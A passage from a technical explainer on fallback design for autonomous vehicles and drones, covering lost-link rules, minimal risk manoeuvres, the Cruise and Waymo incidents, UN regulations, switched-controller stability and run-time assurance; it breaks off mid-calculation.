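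A proposed set of rules, Part 108, would allow such flights routinely, without individual waivers. The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025 and had 16 months to issue the final version. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that on 3 December 2026, four days before the deadline, the rule was still under government review, where it had been since 10 July. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would sometimes have to yield to a drone, though not when it is arriving at or leaving an airport. This is disputed, and in January 2026 the FAA reopened public comment on who should give way. The question bears on lost links because a drone flying home alone has to avoid other aircraft without its operator's help, which is easier if those aircraft transmit their positions.

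European Union rules are more explicit about lost links. An untethered drone in classes C1 to C3, the main classes of ready-made drones for low-risk flights, must have a reliable and predictable way to recover the link or to end the flight with less danger to others. It must also warn the pilot of a low battery early enough for a safe landing. These rules let the manufacturer choose between return and landing. Flights beyond visual range usually fall into a higher-risk category, in which the operator needs an authorisation based on a risk assessment or, in some standard cases, a declaration.

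Many countries base that assessment on a method called SORA. It divides the airspace into the planned flight area, a contingency area around it, and the area beyond, which the drone must not reach. PX4 can reproduce this with two geofences. The drone holds or returns at the inner one and typically terminates the flight at the outer one. The gap between them has to be wide enough for the drone to stop. A drone flying at 12 metres per second and braking at 3 metres per second squared needs 12² / (2 × 3), or 24 metres, and the designer has to add more for tailwind and position errors.

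### Return or land at once

Returning keeps the drone in the air, where a fault may get worse, while landing at once accepts whatever is below. Suppose a damaged drone has a constant probability *h* of crashing in each minute of flight. Over a return of *T* minutes, the probability of a crash is 1 − *e*^(−*hT*). If a crash costs *C* and landing here costs *F*, including the risk to people below and the trouble of fetching the drone, returning is better when

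(1 − *e*^(−*hT*)) × *C* < *F*.

The return in the headwind example takes 7.1 minutes. If the risk of crashing, *h*, is 1 per cent per minute, the drone has about a 7 per cent chance of crashing on the way, so it should return unless a crash would be more than about 14 times as bad as landing immediately. At 10 per cent per minute the chance is about 51 per cent, and it should land immediately unless doing so is more than half as bad as a crash. Nobody will know *h* precisely, but the comparison shows why a failing motor favours landing, while a lost link alone favours returning because it hardly affects the chance of staying in the air.

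Rally points shorten *T* and offer better ground for landing than a random spot. One PX4 setting sends the drone home if the battery allows and otherwise to the nearest rally point, provided it is closer than home. Another restricts landing to rally points. Under this setting, the drone can't take off without one, and if none is available in flight, a multicopter lands where it is. Over a crowd or a motorway, even an emergency landing may be unacceptable. A designer can then add a parachute, which PX4 can release when the battery reaches its lowest level, while there is still enough power to do so.

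Surfacing is an underwater vehicle's equivalent of landing at once. ArduPilot's *Battery Failsafe* for underwater vehicles lists surfacing as a response to a low battery. At the surface, the vehicle can float without using its motors, get a satellite fix and call for a ship. This option requires open water above the vehicle.

Autosub2, a British research submarine, disappeared in February 2005 under the Fimbul Ice Shelf in Antarctica, where the ice was about 200 metres thick. An inquiry could not establish the cause, but considered a loss of power or an abort likely. An abort would have brought the vehicle to the surface for recovery in open water, but under the shelf it would have left the vehicle trapped against the ice, out of reach of any ship.

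A vehicle under ice can reach a safe state only by getting out, so propulsion and navigation have to be fail-operational until it is clear. The designer should disable automatic surfacing once the vehicle passes the ice edge and enable it again on the way back. Faults that would normally trigger an abort should make the vehicle turn back while it still can. The energy reserve has to cover the distance to the ice edge against the current, with a larger margin than a drone needs over open fields, because a vehicle that runs out of power halfway can't be recovered.

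## Stopping in place: automated road vehicles

A car can stop within seconds almost anywhere and needs no energy to stay there, so stopping is the usual fallback for an automated road vehicle. But a car stopped on the road may cause a crash or block an ambulance. The designer has to decide where the car should stop, how long it may stay there and who will move it.

### Minimal risk condition and minimal risk manoeuvre

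Engineers call the end of such a stop a *minimal risk condition*, a "stable, stopped condition" to which a person or the automated system may bring the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), the first part of the standard ISO 23793, takes this definition from the joint ISO and SAE version of J3016. The term comes from J3016, the document in which SAE International, a society of automotive engineers, defines the levels of driving automation. A *minimal risk manoeuvre* is the driving the automated system does to reach a minimal risk condition.

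The standard covers light vehicles at Levels 3 to 5. At Level 3 the car drives itself, but a person must be ready to take over. At Level 4 nobody needs to be ready as long as the car stays within the conditions its designers planned for, such as certain streets or weather. Level 5 has no such limits. At any of these levels, a failure in the automated system or elsewhere in the vehicle can trigger the manoeuvre. The risk of leaving the planned conditions can also trigger it at Levels 3 and 4. At Level 3, it also starts if the person does not respond to a request to take over.

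ISO distinguishes a minimal risk manoeuvre from an ordinary pause. A car that waits briefly and can then drive on is still driving normally. Once the manoeuvre has begun, the system can't return to normal operation by itself. Resuming takes a separate procedure, as it does after an emergency stop on an industrial robot.

The passenger's trip has a status separate from the vehicle's. If a robotaxi parks with a flat tyre, the operator can send another car, and the passenger may still arrive.

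Two other functions can stop the car. Collision avoidance runs in parallel and brakes for obstacles, whether or not anything is wrong with the car. A *failure mitigation strategy* belongs to the vehicle rather than to the automated driving system, and brings the car to a controlled stop if that system can no longer control it. The designer needs this strategy because a computer that has failed completely can't carry out its own fallback.

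### Types of stop

ISO divides the manoeuvres into stops in a traffic lane and stops on the road shoulder. This part of the standard sets detailed requirements and tests only for the two simplest manoeuvres, the straight stop (type 1) and the in-lane stop (type 2).

| Manoeuvre | What the car does | What has to work | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight stop | Brakes and stays stable | Brakes and some detection of obstacles | On the path ahead, possibly across a lane line |
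| In-lane stop | Brakes while following the lane | Also steering and a way to locate the lane | In its own lane |
| Road-shoulder stop | Leaves the traffic lanes, then stops | Also a view of neighbouring traffic and of free space on the shoulder | Beside the traffic |

Each step down the table leaves the car in a better place but needs more working equipment. The straight stop is useful when the car can no longer detect the lane, but on a bend it may take the car out of its lane. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared. It needs 20² / (2 × 4), or 50 metres, to stop. On a curve with a radius of 500 metres, a car that goes straight drifts sideways by about 50² / (2 × 500), or 2.5 metres. A typical car has less than a metre to spare on each side of its lane, so it would end up partly in the next lane or off the road. Braking half as hard would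 double the stopping distance and quadruple the drift.

This complicates one of the standard's principles, that the car should stop in the safest achievable way rather than as quickly as possible. Gentle braking protects the car from the traffic behind it and leaves time to look for a better place to stop, but a car that can't follow its lane may have to brake harder.

The standard allows a car to change from one type of stop to another during the manoeuvre. A car heading for the shoulder might find a parked lorry there and stop in its lane instead. The car may also break traffic rules if this lowers the risk, for example by stopping where stopping is normally illegal.

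The standard does not cover the detection of failures or the decision to begin the manoeuvre. ISO explains that there are too many possible causes and that the industry has not agreed on how to classify them. A vehicle can therefore meet the requirements for an in-lane stop and still begin the stop too late or for the wrong reason.

### Stopping now or driving to an exit

A stopped car accumulates risk for as long as it stands in the road. Suppose a car on a motorway has a partial sensor failure. In this invented example, the crash risk is 0.0001 per second while driving, 0.00001 per second while standing in the lane, and 0.000002 per second while standing on the shoulder. The car could reach a shoulder in 20 seconds or the nearest exit in 60 seconds, and a recovery crew would need 20 minutes to reach the car.

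| Choice | Risk while driving | Risk while standing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Close to zero | 1,200 × 0.00001 = 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Drive to the exit and park | 60 × 0.0001 = 0.006 | Close to zero | 0.006 |
| Drive to the shoulder | 20 × 0.0001 = 0.002 | 1,200 × 0.000002 = 0.0024 | 0.0044 |

Stopping in the lane is the safest choice in the first second but the most dangerous over the whole 20 minutes. Its risk reaches that of driving to the exit after 0.006 / 0.00001, or 600 seconds. So if the car can't reach the shoulder, it should stop in the lane only if it can expect help within ten minutes. If it can reach the shoulder, the limit drops to 250 seconds, or about four minutes, when stopping in the lane and using the shoulder both carry a risk of 0.0025.

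A worse fault changes the answer. If the sensor failure made driving five times as dangerous, the drive to the exit would carry a risk of 0.03, and stopping in the lane would be better unless help took more than 50 minutes. The shoulder option would carry a risk of 0.0124, almost the same as stopping in the lane.

Nobody knows these rates precisely for a particular car, and crashes differ in severity. A slow collision on a city street may only dent a bumper, while a lorry hitting a stationary car on a motorway may kill everyone in it. The calculation also leaves out harm other than crashes, such as a delayed ambulance. Even so, a designer can use it to find which number matters most, which is often the time until help arrives.

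### Cruise: pulling over after a collision

A car that moves to a better stopping place has to be able to do so safely. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 6 metres. She survived with serious injuries.

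The software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. After a minor side collision, it is sensible for a car to leave the lane, because staying there might cause a second crash. But this car had already stopped, and moving again caused further injury. Cruise later recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay still after certain collisions. California suspended the company's permits for driverless operation about three weeks after the crash.

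In terms of the motorway example, the risk of moving after such an impact was far higher than in ordinary driving, and the software used the wrong figure. A designer can prevent this by letting the car pull over only if there is evidence that nobody is under or against it. Without that evidence, the car should stay where it is and call for help. This rule will sometimes leave a car blocking a lane after a harmless scrape, which seems acceptable on a city street. The choice is harder on a motorway, because staying still also exposes an injured person to fast traffic.

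### Waymo: a power cut across San Francisco

A robotaxi company also has to consider what happens when many of its cars stop at once. On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to roughly 30 per cent of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Alphabet's robotaxi company, Waymo, had hundreds of cars on the streets.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company's account of the day, explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Sometimes a car also sends a remote employee a request to confirm that it should go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the driving software could evidently handle most of them. But the outage produced so many requests that a backlog built up, and some cars waited at junctions that were already congested.

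Waymo's data showed 1,593 stoppages in the affected area, according to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site. The company told the site that just over 800 of its cars had entered the area between noon and 11 p.m., an average of about two stoppages per car. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure is probably a count of stoppages, not vehicles.

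SFCTA reports at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car manually. At least three cars hindered emergency crews, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage.

City staff also had trouble reaching Waymo. They called its hotline for first responders 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold, the head of the city's emergency department told a hearing in March 2026. The mayor eventually got through by contacting the company's executives.

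Waymo could have suspended its service earlier. A company manager told the hearing that Waymo had not immediately cancelled trips in progress because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations safely. The power company's estimates of when power would return were also too optimistic. When Waymo suspended the service, it told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

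A robotaxi waiting at a junction where the traffic signals are out is still on its trip. Under ISO's definitions, this wait can count as normal driving, in which case the car has not begun a minimal risk manoeuvre and nothing prompts it to look for a better place to stop. A designer can close this gap with a time limit. If the car's request for help gets no answer within, say, 30 seconds, the car should cross under its usual rule for dark signals or, if it can't do so safely, leave the junction and park.

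### Why remote help runs out

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. If all of them had been on duty and had served only the cars in the outage area, each would have had about 11 cars. That staffing is enough when cars rarely need help, but in a power cut many cars need it within the same hour.

Suppose, using invented rates, that 70 assistants can each answer two requests a minute, or 140 in total. If the cars send 200 requests a minute, the backlog grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one has to wait more than four minutes (600 / 140). If the rate then drops to 100 a minute, the backlog shrinks by only 40 a minute and takes another 15 minutes to clear. The same staff could have kept up from the start if the cars had sent 130 requests a minute.

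The backlog can't grow without limit, because a car that is waiting for an answer usually sends no new requests. But the growth slows only because more cars are stopped in the road. Those cars cause congestion, which may lead other cars to request help.

A long queue for help can also make the right fallback for one broken car wrong for a fleet. In the motorway example, stopping in the lane carries a risk of 0.003 if help arrives in five minutes, compared with 0.006 for driving to the exit. If a hundred other cars need the same crew and the wait becomes 40 minutes, the risk of stopping rises to 0.024, four times that of driving to the exit.

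The designer should test the fallback under the worst conditions in which the whole fleet might need it at once. Remote help can fail just when it is needed, as a satellite's spare sensors can in a solar flare. In San Francisco, the power cut left vehicles everywhere needing help at the same time, so help was slow to arrive.

Many vehicles in a fleet can also stop because of a shared fault. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis operated by the Chinese technology company Baidu stopped in Wuhan. Separate breakdowns are unlikely to explain so many stops.

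Extra remote staff help little when many cars share a fault, especially if the fault affects the connection the staff work through. Cars are better protected if each one carries what it needs to reach a tolerable stopping place, including a map and a planner that work without the company's servers. An operator can also install new software on a small part of the fleet first, so that an error stops only those cars.

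### What Waymo changed

Waymo described its confirmation requests as a precaution from its early deployment that had worked in smaller outages. After the power cut, it began updating its cars with information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also planned to revise its emergency procedures and first responder training. At the March hearing, the company mentioned further changes, which SFCTA lists as adjustments to the driving system, more training for hotline dispatchers and a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

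Reducing the number of requests is probably the most effective of these measures. In the invented example, cutting requests by a third would bring them down to 133 a minute, just within the assistants' capacity. The company would need to hire about 30 more assistants to achieve the same result, and they would have little to do on a normal day.

But reducing confirmations also gives people fewer chances to catch a mistake. Whether the change makes the cars safer overall depends on how often the assistants used to overrule the software at dark junctions. If they almost always agreed with it, the requests did little except add delay.

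Putting the most urgent requests first helps even without extra capacity. A car in front of a fire station should not wait behind one parked at a kerb. For this to work, each request has to include the car's position and what it is blocking.

Outsiders can't easily judge whether these changes are enough. The company declined to tell the hearing how long its cars had obstructed traffic, how many remote operators it had for each car, or when it would increase its capacity.

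An operator can also act before the queue forms. Waymo paused service again during flooding in November 2026. A pause costs money and strands some passengers, but cars already parked need no help at a junction. The pause has to begin while the roads are still clear enough for the cars to reach their parking places, so the operator needs a trigger other than the number of stalled cars, such as a report from the power company or a flood warning. One such report is not enough, because the repair estimates in San Francisco were too optimistic.

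### What the UN rules require

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, in two versions. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries to take into their own law. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each signatory follows its own national process and may adopt all or part of the regulation. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, and it applies to cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

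Regulation 185 was still a draft after the June vote, according to the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July. It will be adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027, six months after the notice, unless more than one-fifth of the participating countries object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had estimated that entry into force would take roughly a month.

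Under the rules, a manufacturer must show that its system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. The manufacturer must also have an audited safety management system, monitor its vehicles after release and equip them to record safety-relevant data. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on this kind of evidence than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The manufacturer therefore has to make its own case that its fallbacks are good enough.

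The rules call the end of a fallback a *mitigated risk condition*. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance that describes this as a vehicle fully stopped with its parking brake on, and perhaps its hazard lights. The vehicle could be in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot. The rules specify when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how or where.

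Some automated cars rely on a person to take over. If that person is absent or does not respond, the car has to bring itself to a mitigated risk condition, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT. A car designed to run without such a person has to handle every fallback itself. In April 2026, the experts who wrote the guidance recommended leaving out one explanation of fallbacks because they had not fully explored how the two kinds of vehicle should differ.

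The freedom to choose a stopping place makes sense because a rule requiring the shoulder would be useless on a street without one. But it leaves a gap in reporting. Manufacturers must report a vehicle that fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needs to. In a paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE pointed out that the text does not require a report if the vehicle reaches the condition in an unsafe place (a term the regulation does not define) or conflicts with other traffic on the way. On this reading, if a robotaxi stopped across the exit of a fire station, the stop would not count as a failure under this requirement. Regulators who want to learn from events like the San Francisco outage will need reports on where vehicles stopped and for how long.

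The work continues. In September 2026 the United Kingdom submitted a paper on open questions about the mitigated risk condition, including its definition, how to assess its risk and what the manufacturer must do afterwards. A second British paper, from October, deals with remote support and distinguishes four kinds, according to GlobalAutoRegs:

- *Remote termination*: someone disables the automated driving feature until further notice.
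- *Remote fleet management*: someone observes the vehicles but does not drive them.
- *Remote assistance*: someone gives the vehicle information while it continues to drive itself.
- *Remote driving*: someone drives the vehicle from a distance.

The paper raises the possibility of new requirements for what a vehicle does when expected support does not arrive. Such a requirement would apply to Waymo's problem, because a confirmation at a dark junction is a form of remote assistance. The United States is also updating its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on remote assistance and dealing with emergency crews, but the consultation runs until July 2027.

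### How minimal is "minimal risk"?

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who specialises in automated driving, has criticised the term "minimal risk condition" as ambiguous. "Minimal" could mean the lowest risk the car can achieve, a risk low enough to accept, or simply a lower risk than that of driving on. These levels of risk can differ widely. If a car's steering fails in the middle lane of a motorway, stopping there may be the best available option and still be very dangerous.

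The definition of a minimal risk condition requires less than the name suggests. The condition must be stable and stopped, and it must be intended to reduce the risk of a crash. The definition sets no limit on the remaining risk, sets no time limit and does not mention people who are harmed without a crash, such as a patient in a delayed ambulance. A minimal risk condition is therefore not always a safe state. The UN's word "mitigated" is more accurate, because it means only that the risk is lower than it would otherwise have been.

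The ambiguity matters most when a company, a regulator and a fire department discuss the same event. The company may report that every car reached a minimal risk condition while the fire department reports that the cars blocked its engines, and both can be right. A designer can avoid this misunderstanding by specifying, for each type of stop, where it may end, how long the car may stay there and who will move it. The time limit for an in-lane stop might be 15 minutes on a quiet street and two minutes on a motorway. If the operator can't meet the limit, the stop is not an acceptable fallback for that road.

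### Letting people at the scene move the car

A firefighter can wave a human driver out of the way, or push the car aside if it has broken down. A driverless car may not respond to gestures, and its brakes may hold it in place. In San Francisco, responders had to move stalled driverless cars themselves while attending to emergencies. City officials and Waymo agreed at a hearing that the company relied too much on responders to move its cars.

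The draft UN guidance addresses part of the problem. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a British proposal from April 2026 explains how a vehicle should detect and respond to instructions from road-safety agents such as police officers. Agents may use lights, sirens, spoken messages or signs to tell the vehicle to pull over, move out of the way or avoid a certain road. The manufacturer can meet the requirement by using remote staff or by letting the agent drive the car.

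Remote staff can check who is giving the instruction and what is around the car, but they may be unreachable in the kind of event that brings out the emergency services. A control on the car works without a phone call, but a thief or prankster could misuse it. A designer could reduce that risk by letting the control move the car only at walking pace and just far enough to clear a junction. The control should also stay locked after a collision until someone has checked under the car, because a person may be trapped there, as happened in the Cruise crash.

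California also regulates the operator's response. A state law lets emergency crews declare an area off limits to automated vehicles and sets rules for communication between the two. The city supervisor who sponsored the San Francisco hearing contrasted the law's 30-second limit with the roughly 50 minutes city staff had spent on hold. An instruction to avoid an area keeps more cars from arriving, but cars already inside still need somewhere to go.

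Refuges would give cars somewhere to stop. The operator would choose these places in advance, much like a drone's rally points, and they could be lay-bys, car parks or stretches of kerb away from fire stations and hospitals. Each car could keep track of the nearest refuge it can still reach. In a large outage, the refuges would have to hold hundreds of cars. The operator therefore needs to count the spaces and spread the cars among them, so that the queue at the junction doesn't just move to the entrance of a car park.

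### Why stopping remains the default

Despite these failures, stopping is still the best last resort for most road vehicles. A stationary car can't run anyone over. Stopping needs fewer working parts than any other fallback, and a straight stop can work when the car can no longer locate its lane. Stopping also gives people time to find out what went wrong. In the Cruise crash, the woman would have been better off if the car had stayed where it first stopped.

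A company that fears criticism for blocked streets may also make its cars stop too rarely. Waymo told the San Francisco hearing that its cars had 88 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the city. The figure is Waymo's own and does not count delayed ambulances. But if it is even roughly right, preventing stalls by making the cars take more risks at junctions could easily do more harm than good.

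The stronger objection is to a car stopping wherever it happens to be when it can still drive. The cars in San Francisco had working brakes, steering and sensors, and most could have crossed the junction or parked around the corner. Such a car should by default leave the junction and park at the nearest suitable place, and stop in the lane only if it can't do so safely. A car with a serious fault, or one that may have hit a person, should stop at once and stay there.

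## Switching controllers without losing stability or safety

A fallback mode often has its own controller, the program that turns measurements into commands for the motors or brakes. The substation drone may inspect a transformer under one controller, hover under a second and fly home under a third. Even if each works well alone, switching between them can make the drone swing out of control. Switching too late can also leave the new controller with no way to avoid a crash.

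### The drone as a hybrid automaton

A *hybrid automaton* is a state machine in which physical quantities keep changing inside each state. It has four parts:

- *Modes*, such as active or returning.
- *Continuous motion*: equations for how position, speed and energy change in each mode.
- *Guards*: conditions on these quantities that allow a transition to another mode.
- *Resets*: values that the transition itself changes at once, such as a clock that goes back to zero.

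The table gives a simplified automaton for the drone. At 400 watts, it uses 0.11 watt-hours (Wh) per second.

| Mode | Continuous motion | Guard | Next mode and reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standby in the dock | Position fixed, energy rising | Launch command and enough charge | Active; flight clock set to zero |
| Active | Position follows the route, energy falling | Wind too strong | Standby in the air; hover clock set to zero |
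| Active | As above | Inspection over, or energy down to the reserve | Returning; breakpoint stored |
| Standby in the air | Position held, energy falling, hover clock running | Wind has dropped | Active |
| Standby in the air | As above | Hover clock at 60 seconds, or energy down to the reserve | Returning |
| Returning | Distance to the dock shrinking, energy falling | Landed in the dock | Stopped; motor commands set to zero |

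A guard only permits a transition. To force one, the designer adds an *invariant*, a condition that must hold for as long as the system stays in a mode. For the active mode, the invariant is that the energy exceeds the reserve, so the drone has to leave the mode when it no longer does. Two guards can hold at the same time, for example if the wind rises just as the energy reaches the reserve, so the designer has to give one priority.

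An ordinary state machine shows which transitions are possible. The hybrid automaton also shows the drone's position and speed at each transition, which determine whether the next controller can take over safely.

### How two stable controllers can make an unstable drone

A controller is stable if it brings the drone back to its target after a disturbance. Suppose a gust pushes the hovering drone sideways. Two controllers are available, and each pulls the drone back like a damped spring. If *x* is the distance from the target and *v* the sideways speed, the acceleration is

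−*kx* − 0.2*v*

where *k* is 1 for a gentle controller and 4 for a stiff one. Either would bring the drone to rest at its target.

Suppose the software uses the stiff controller whenever the drone moves towards the target and the gentle one whenever it moves away. The drone starts at rest, 1 metre off target. The stiff controller pulls it in so hard that it passes the target at 1.84 metres per second. The gentle controller then needs almost 1.5 seconds to stop it, 1.59 metres away on the other side. Every half-swing increases the error by 59 per cent, so after five of them, or about 11 seconds, the drone is 10 metres off target. Under the gentle controller alone, the swing would have shrunk to about a third of a metre in the same time.

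The error grows because the stiff controller brings the drone up to 1.84 metres per second within 1 metre, while the gentle one needs 1.59 metres to stop it. With the opposite rule, gentle on the way in and stiff on the way out, each half-swing cuts the error to 39 per cent of its previous value, and the drone settles faster than under either controller alone. *Stability of bimodal planar linear switched systems* (2021) notes that switching can stabilise a system whose separate parts are all unstable. A designer therefore can't judge a switched system by testing each controller separately.

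### How long to wait between switches

One remedy is to wait long enough between switches for each controller to remove the disturbance that the last switch caused. To calculate the wait, engineers use a *Lyapunov function*, *V*, which measures how far the system is from its target and is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. For the swinging drone, *V* could be *kx*² + *v*², which is proportional to the energy of the swing. When the stiff controller replaces the gentle one at the end of a swing, *k* rises from 1 to 4, so *V* quadruples even though the drone has not moved.

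Suppose that *V* decays at a rate of at least *λ* in every mode, and that no switch multiplies it by more than *μ*. After *N* switches in *T* seconds,

*V*(*T*) ≤ *μ*^*N* × *e*^(−*λT*) × *V*(0).

The decay outweighs the jumps in the long run if the average time between switches, *T*/*N*, is greater than ln(*μ*)/*λ*. With *μ* = 4 and *λ* = 0.5 per second, the threshold is about 2.8 seconds. A system that averages more than that between switches will settle, whatever order it uses its controllers in.

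This average is called the *average dwell time*. Hespanha and Morse proved in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (1999) that for any finite set of stable linear modes, some average dwell time is long enough to keep the switched system stable. The formula above follows from the inequalities used in their proof. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since with the opposite switching rule, the drone in the example changes controllers every 1.2 seconds on average and still settles.

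An average dwell time also permits bursts of rapid switching. Hespanha and Morse allow up to *N*₀ + *T*/*τ* switches in *T* seconds, where *τ* is the average dwell time and *N*₀, the *chatter bound*, is the number of extra switches. With *N*₀ = 3 and *τ* = 4 seconds, the three extra switches could multiply *V* by 4³, or 64, and the bound on *V* would take 27 seconds to fall to its starting value. Since *V* grows with the square of the drone's distance from its target, the drone could drift to eight times its starting distance. The system is mathematically stable, but a drone hovering near a transformer might hit it before settling.

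A designer can't assume that a minimum time between switches (dwell time) that guarantees stability will still guarantee it when enforced only as an average. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2025) gives a counterexample.

Keeping a controller active for a minimum time can be dangerous. Hespanha and Morse warn that the state of some nonlinear systems may grow without bound before the supervisor is allowed to switch. The minimum time should therefore apply before the drone returns to its main controller, but should never delay a switch to the fallback.

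### Hysteresis

If the drone suspends its inspection whenever the wind exceeds 12 metres per second, a wind that fluctuates around 12 will make it switch back and forth many times a minute. Engineers call this *chattering*. It wears out motors, interrupts the task and can violate the dwell-time condition.

*Hysteresis* prevents this by using different thresholds for leaving a mode and returning to it. The drone could stop when the wind reaches 12 metres per second and resume only when it falls below 9. Small fluctuations then don't change the mode. The gap should be wider than the normal variation in the measurement, but a very wide gap would keep the drone waiting in weather it could handle.

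Hespanha and Morse apply hysteresis to a supervisor that chooses among several controllers. For each one, the supervisor keeps a running score of recent errors, in which old errors fade away. It changes controllers only if the current score is at least 1 + *h* times the best alternative. If *m* is the number of controllers and the scores fade at a rate of 2*λ*, the average time between switches is at least

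ln(1 + *h*) / (2*λm*)

apart from a limited number of extra switches. With two controllers, *h* = 0.5 and *λ* = 0.05 per second, this is about 2 seconds. If the dwell-time condition requires 2.8 seconds, the designer can raise *h* to about 0.75 or make the scores fade more slowly. Either change leaves a poor controller in charge for longer.

The strictest approach is to *latch* the fallback mode, as an emergency stop does. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on safety filters, distinguishes latched systems from unlatched ones, which return control as soon as the trigger disappears. A latched system waits for a separate release condition, such as a completed manoeuvre or an operator's decision. PX4, for example, does not cancel a return to base when its energy estimate improves.

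### Handing over smoothly

Even a single switch can cause a jolt if the two controllers send different commands. Suppose the drone leans 8 degrees into a steady wind to stay in place. Its main controller arrived at this angle by adding up position errors over time. If the backup starts from zero, it levels the drone, and the wind accelerates the drone at about 1.4 metres per second squared, moving it 70 centimetres in the first second.

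The remedy is to start the backup from the current angle, so that its first command matches the main controller's last command. In the hybrid automaton, this is a reset. The backup should get the angle from measurements of the aircraft, because the main controller may have failed and its memory may be wrong.

A designer can also blend the two commands over a short time. This is gentler, but it delays the backup's full effect. If a drone flying at 12 metres per second builds up its braking over half a second instead of braking fully at once, it needs about 3 metres more to stop. Blending can also turn two safe commands into a dangerous one. If one controller steers left around a pylon and the other steers right, the average of their commands steers the drone straight into it.

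### Simplex: a simple controller behind a complex one

The *Simplex architecture* lets a system use a complex controller that nobody can fully verify, as long as a simple, verified one is ready to take over. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and illustrates it with a sorting program.

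Suppose a new program sorts lists quickly but may contain errors, while an old one is slow but verified. The system lets the new program rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any. When the program finishes, a checker goes through the list once to check the order. If the order is wrong or the program takes too long, the old program sorts the list instead, so the result is always correct even if the new program is very bad.

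Checking a controller is harder because often nobody can say whether a single command is right. But the monitor can calculate what state the command would put the system in, and it accepts the command only if the simple controller could still recover from that state. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated, while its secondary controller uses methods that were developed for the Boeing 747 and had been in service for more than 25 years. He writes that the aircraft, when flown by the normal controller, should stay within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller can keep it stable.

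The designer still has to verify that the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller or the monitor, and that the simple controller runs on time and works despite the expected faults. Running both controllers on one computer is therefore risky unless that computer strictly separates their memory and processing time.

### Run-time assurance

*Run-time assurance* extends this idea to aircraft functions in general. The standards organisation ASTM International describes it in *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) for drones that contain software or hardware without the usual aviation certification. The uncertified part, called the *complex function* in F3269, could be a learned autopilot, a cheap commercial component or a person.

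Four certified components surround the complex function:

- An *input manager* checks incoming data.
- A *safety monitor* looks for behaviour that would take the aircraft out of a safe state.
- One or more *recovery functions* can take over.
- A *switch* passes on commands from exactly one source at a time.

The monitor may give control back when the complex function behaves acceptably again. ASTM requires the designer to prevent harmful jolts during a switch and to account for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery. It also recommends preventing chattering, which is rapid switching back and forth between controllers.

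The system protects the aircraft only in conditions where both a monitor and a recovery function work. ASTM calls these conditions the system's *coverage*. If the drone's monitor detects obstacles only in daylight and its recovery function works only in winds below 10 metres per second, coverage requires both conditions, so the drone may not rely on the system at dusk, even in calm air.

This approach moves certification to simpler parts but does not remove it. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, members of the group that revised the standard, explain in their paper *ASTM F3269* that the certified components must meet the level of assurance that the complex function would have needed. ASTM also warns against using run-time assurance to make up for a poorly designed complex function.

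Hobbs and colleagues describe how one such system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), saved a student F-16 pilot over Arizona in May 2016. The student lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor radioed three times for the student to recover. At the third call, Auto GCAS took control, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. In this case the pilot was the complex function, with a standard manoeuvre as the backup.

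The developers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" first among its requirements, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions third. The system must not act during aerial refuelling or landing, for example, because a sudden pull-up could cause an accident. The inspection drone needs similar exceptions, so its backup controller should not command a climb while the dock's cover is closing over the drone.

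### The recoverable set

The monitor has to switch to the backup controller while the backup can still bring the system to safety. The states from which it can do so make up the *recoverable set*. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time, so its state is outside the recoverable set.

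Suppose the drone flies towards a wall at 12 metres per second. Its backup takes 0.5 seconds to react and brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The distance it needs is

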